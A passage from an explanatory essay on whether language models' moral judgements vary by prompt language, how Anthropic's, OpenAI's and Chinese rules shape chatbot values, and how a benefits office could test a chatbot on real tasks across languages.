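Early studies had mixed results on whether a model's moral preferences depend on the language of the prompt. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, put 6,500 Moral Machine scenarios to five models in ten languages and found that the same model's preferences changed with the language. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages. Most did not match human preferences closely, but the models matched them about as well in languages with little training text as in those with a lot.

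*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined both the reasoning and the verdicts of 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Native speakers of each language had judged a set of dilemmas. The models matched their judgments best in English, scoring 0.75 out of 1, and worst in Hindi, scoring 0.32. In Chinese they scored 0.62.

Farid and colleagues then had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B rate how far the explanations of the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, drew on each of ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism had the largest share in five languages, from 0.38 to 0.56, and deontology had the largest in Hindi, at 0.38. The explanations in Chinese did not clearly emphasise harmony or the group, even though a Chinese company built the model.

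There is little evidence that dharma explains the Hindi result. The Hindi explanations were shorter, and the models' Hindi verdicts were the least accurate, so a model that writes a few lines about duty may simply be reasoning less thoroughly. An expert checked 20 explanations each in English and Hindi, and the judge model's average error was 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi. Nobody checked its ratings in the other four languages. A principle that works in English may fail in Hindi, so an office that serves people in several languages should test its chatbot in each of them.

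### Company constitutions and Chinese value rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that set out how their models should behave, and neither adopts a single ethical theory. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be good and wise and to rely more on judgement than on rules, which resembles virtue ethics. Anthropic also asks Claude to stay uncertain between moral theories, but adds a few hard constraints, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. These constraints limit what Claude may do but do not require it to stop other people, so they work like Nozick's side constraints. Varshney's criticism concerned an earlier, simpler document.

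OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on authority. Its general aims, which include helping users and preventing harm, can conflict, so it ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. On contested moral questions, the model should describe the main views fairly, but it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Both companies can rewrite these documents when they choose.

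In China, interim measures in force since August 2023 require providers of chatbots offered to the public to uphold the "core socialist values". The measures also ban content that incites subversion or undermines national unity, and require steps to prevent discrimination. A 2024 technical standard, which became a national standard in 2025, sets tests for these duties. Reviewers check at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

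The American documents describe how a model should weigh reasons or instructions, while the Chinese tests examine only its outputs. A Chinese provider can pass with a good filter and a model that reasons as a utilitarian, so the rules give developers little reason to train models in Confucian ethics. A chatbot that followed Yan Ying's example by pointing out the flaws in a government plan might even fail if a reviewer mistook its criticism for subversion.

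### Checking what a model does

Answers to dilemmas are weak evidence of how a model will behave in use. Himmelreich cites psychological research in which some people who gave utilitarian-seeming answers were self-centred rather than impartially concerned for everyone. In 2018 the psychologist Dries Bostyn and colleagues asked people to choose between letting five mice receive an electric shock and directing the shock to one mouse. The participants didn't know the shocks were fake. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did. A language model's answers may be an even poorer guide, since a small change of wording can reverse them.

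A drafter should test the chatbot in its actual job, on cases where the chosen tradition requires something that other theories would not. The benefits office might write 40 such cases, phrase each in four ways and translate them into three languages, which makes 480 conversations. It should repeat these after every update and have people check a sample of the judge model's scores in each language. It should also run the same cases with a plain instruction to be careful, to find out whether the tradition improves the chatbot's answers or only changes their vocabulary.

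Some cases should require the chatbot to act. To test role duty, the office could give the chatbot access to a set of invented claims and have a tester pose first as Meera Rao's landlord and then as her investigator. The chatbot fails if it sends the landlord her file, even if it can explain *vishesha-dharma* perfectly.
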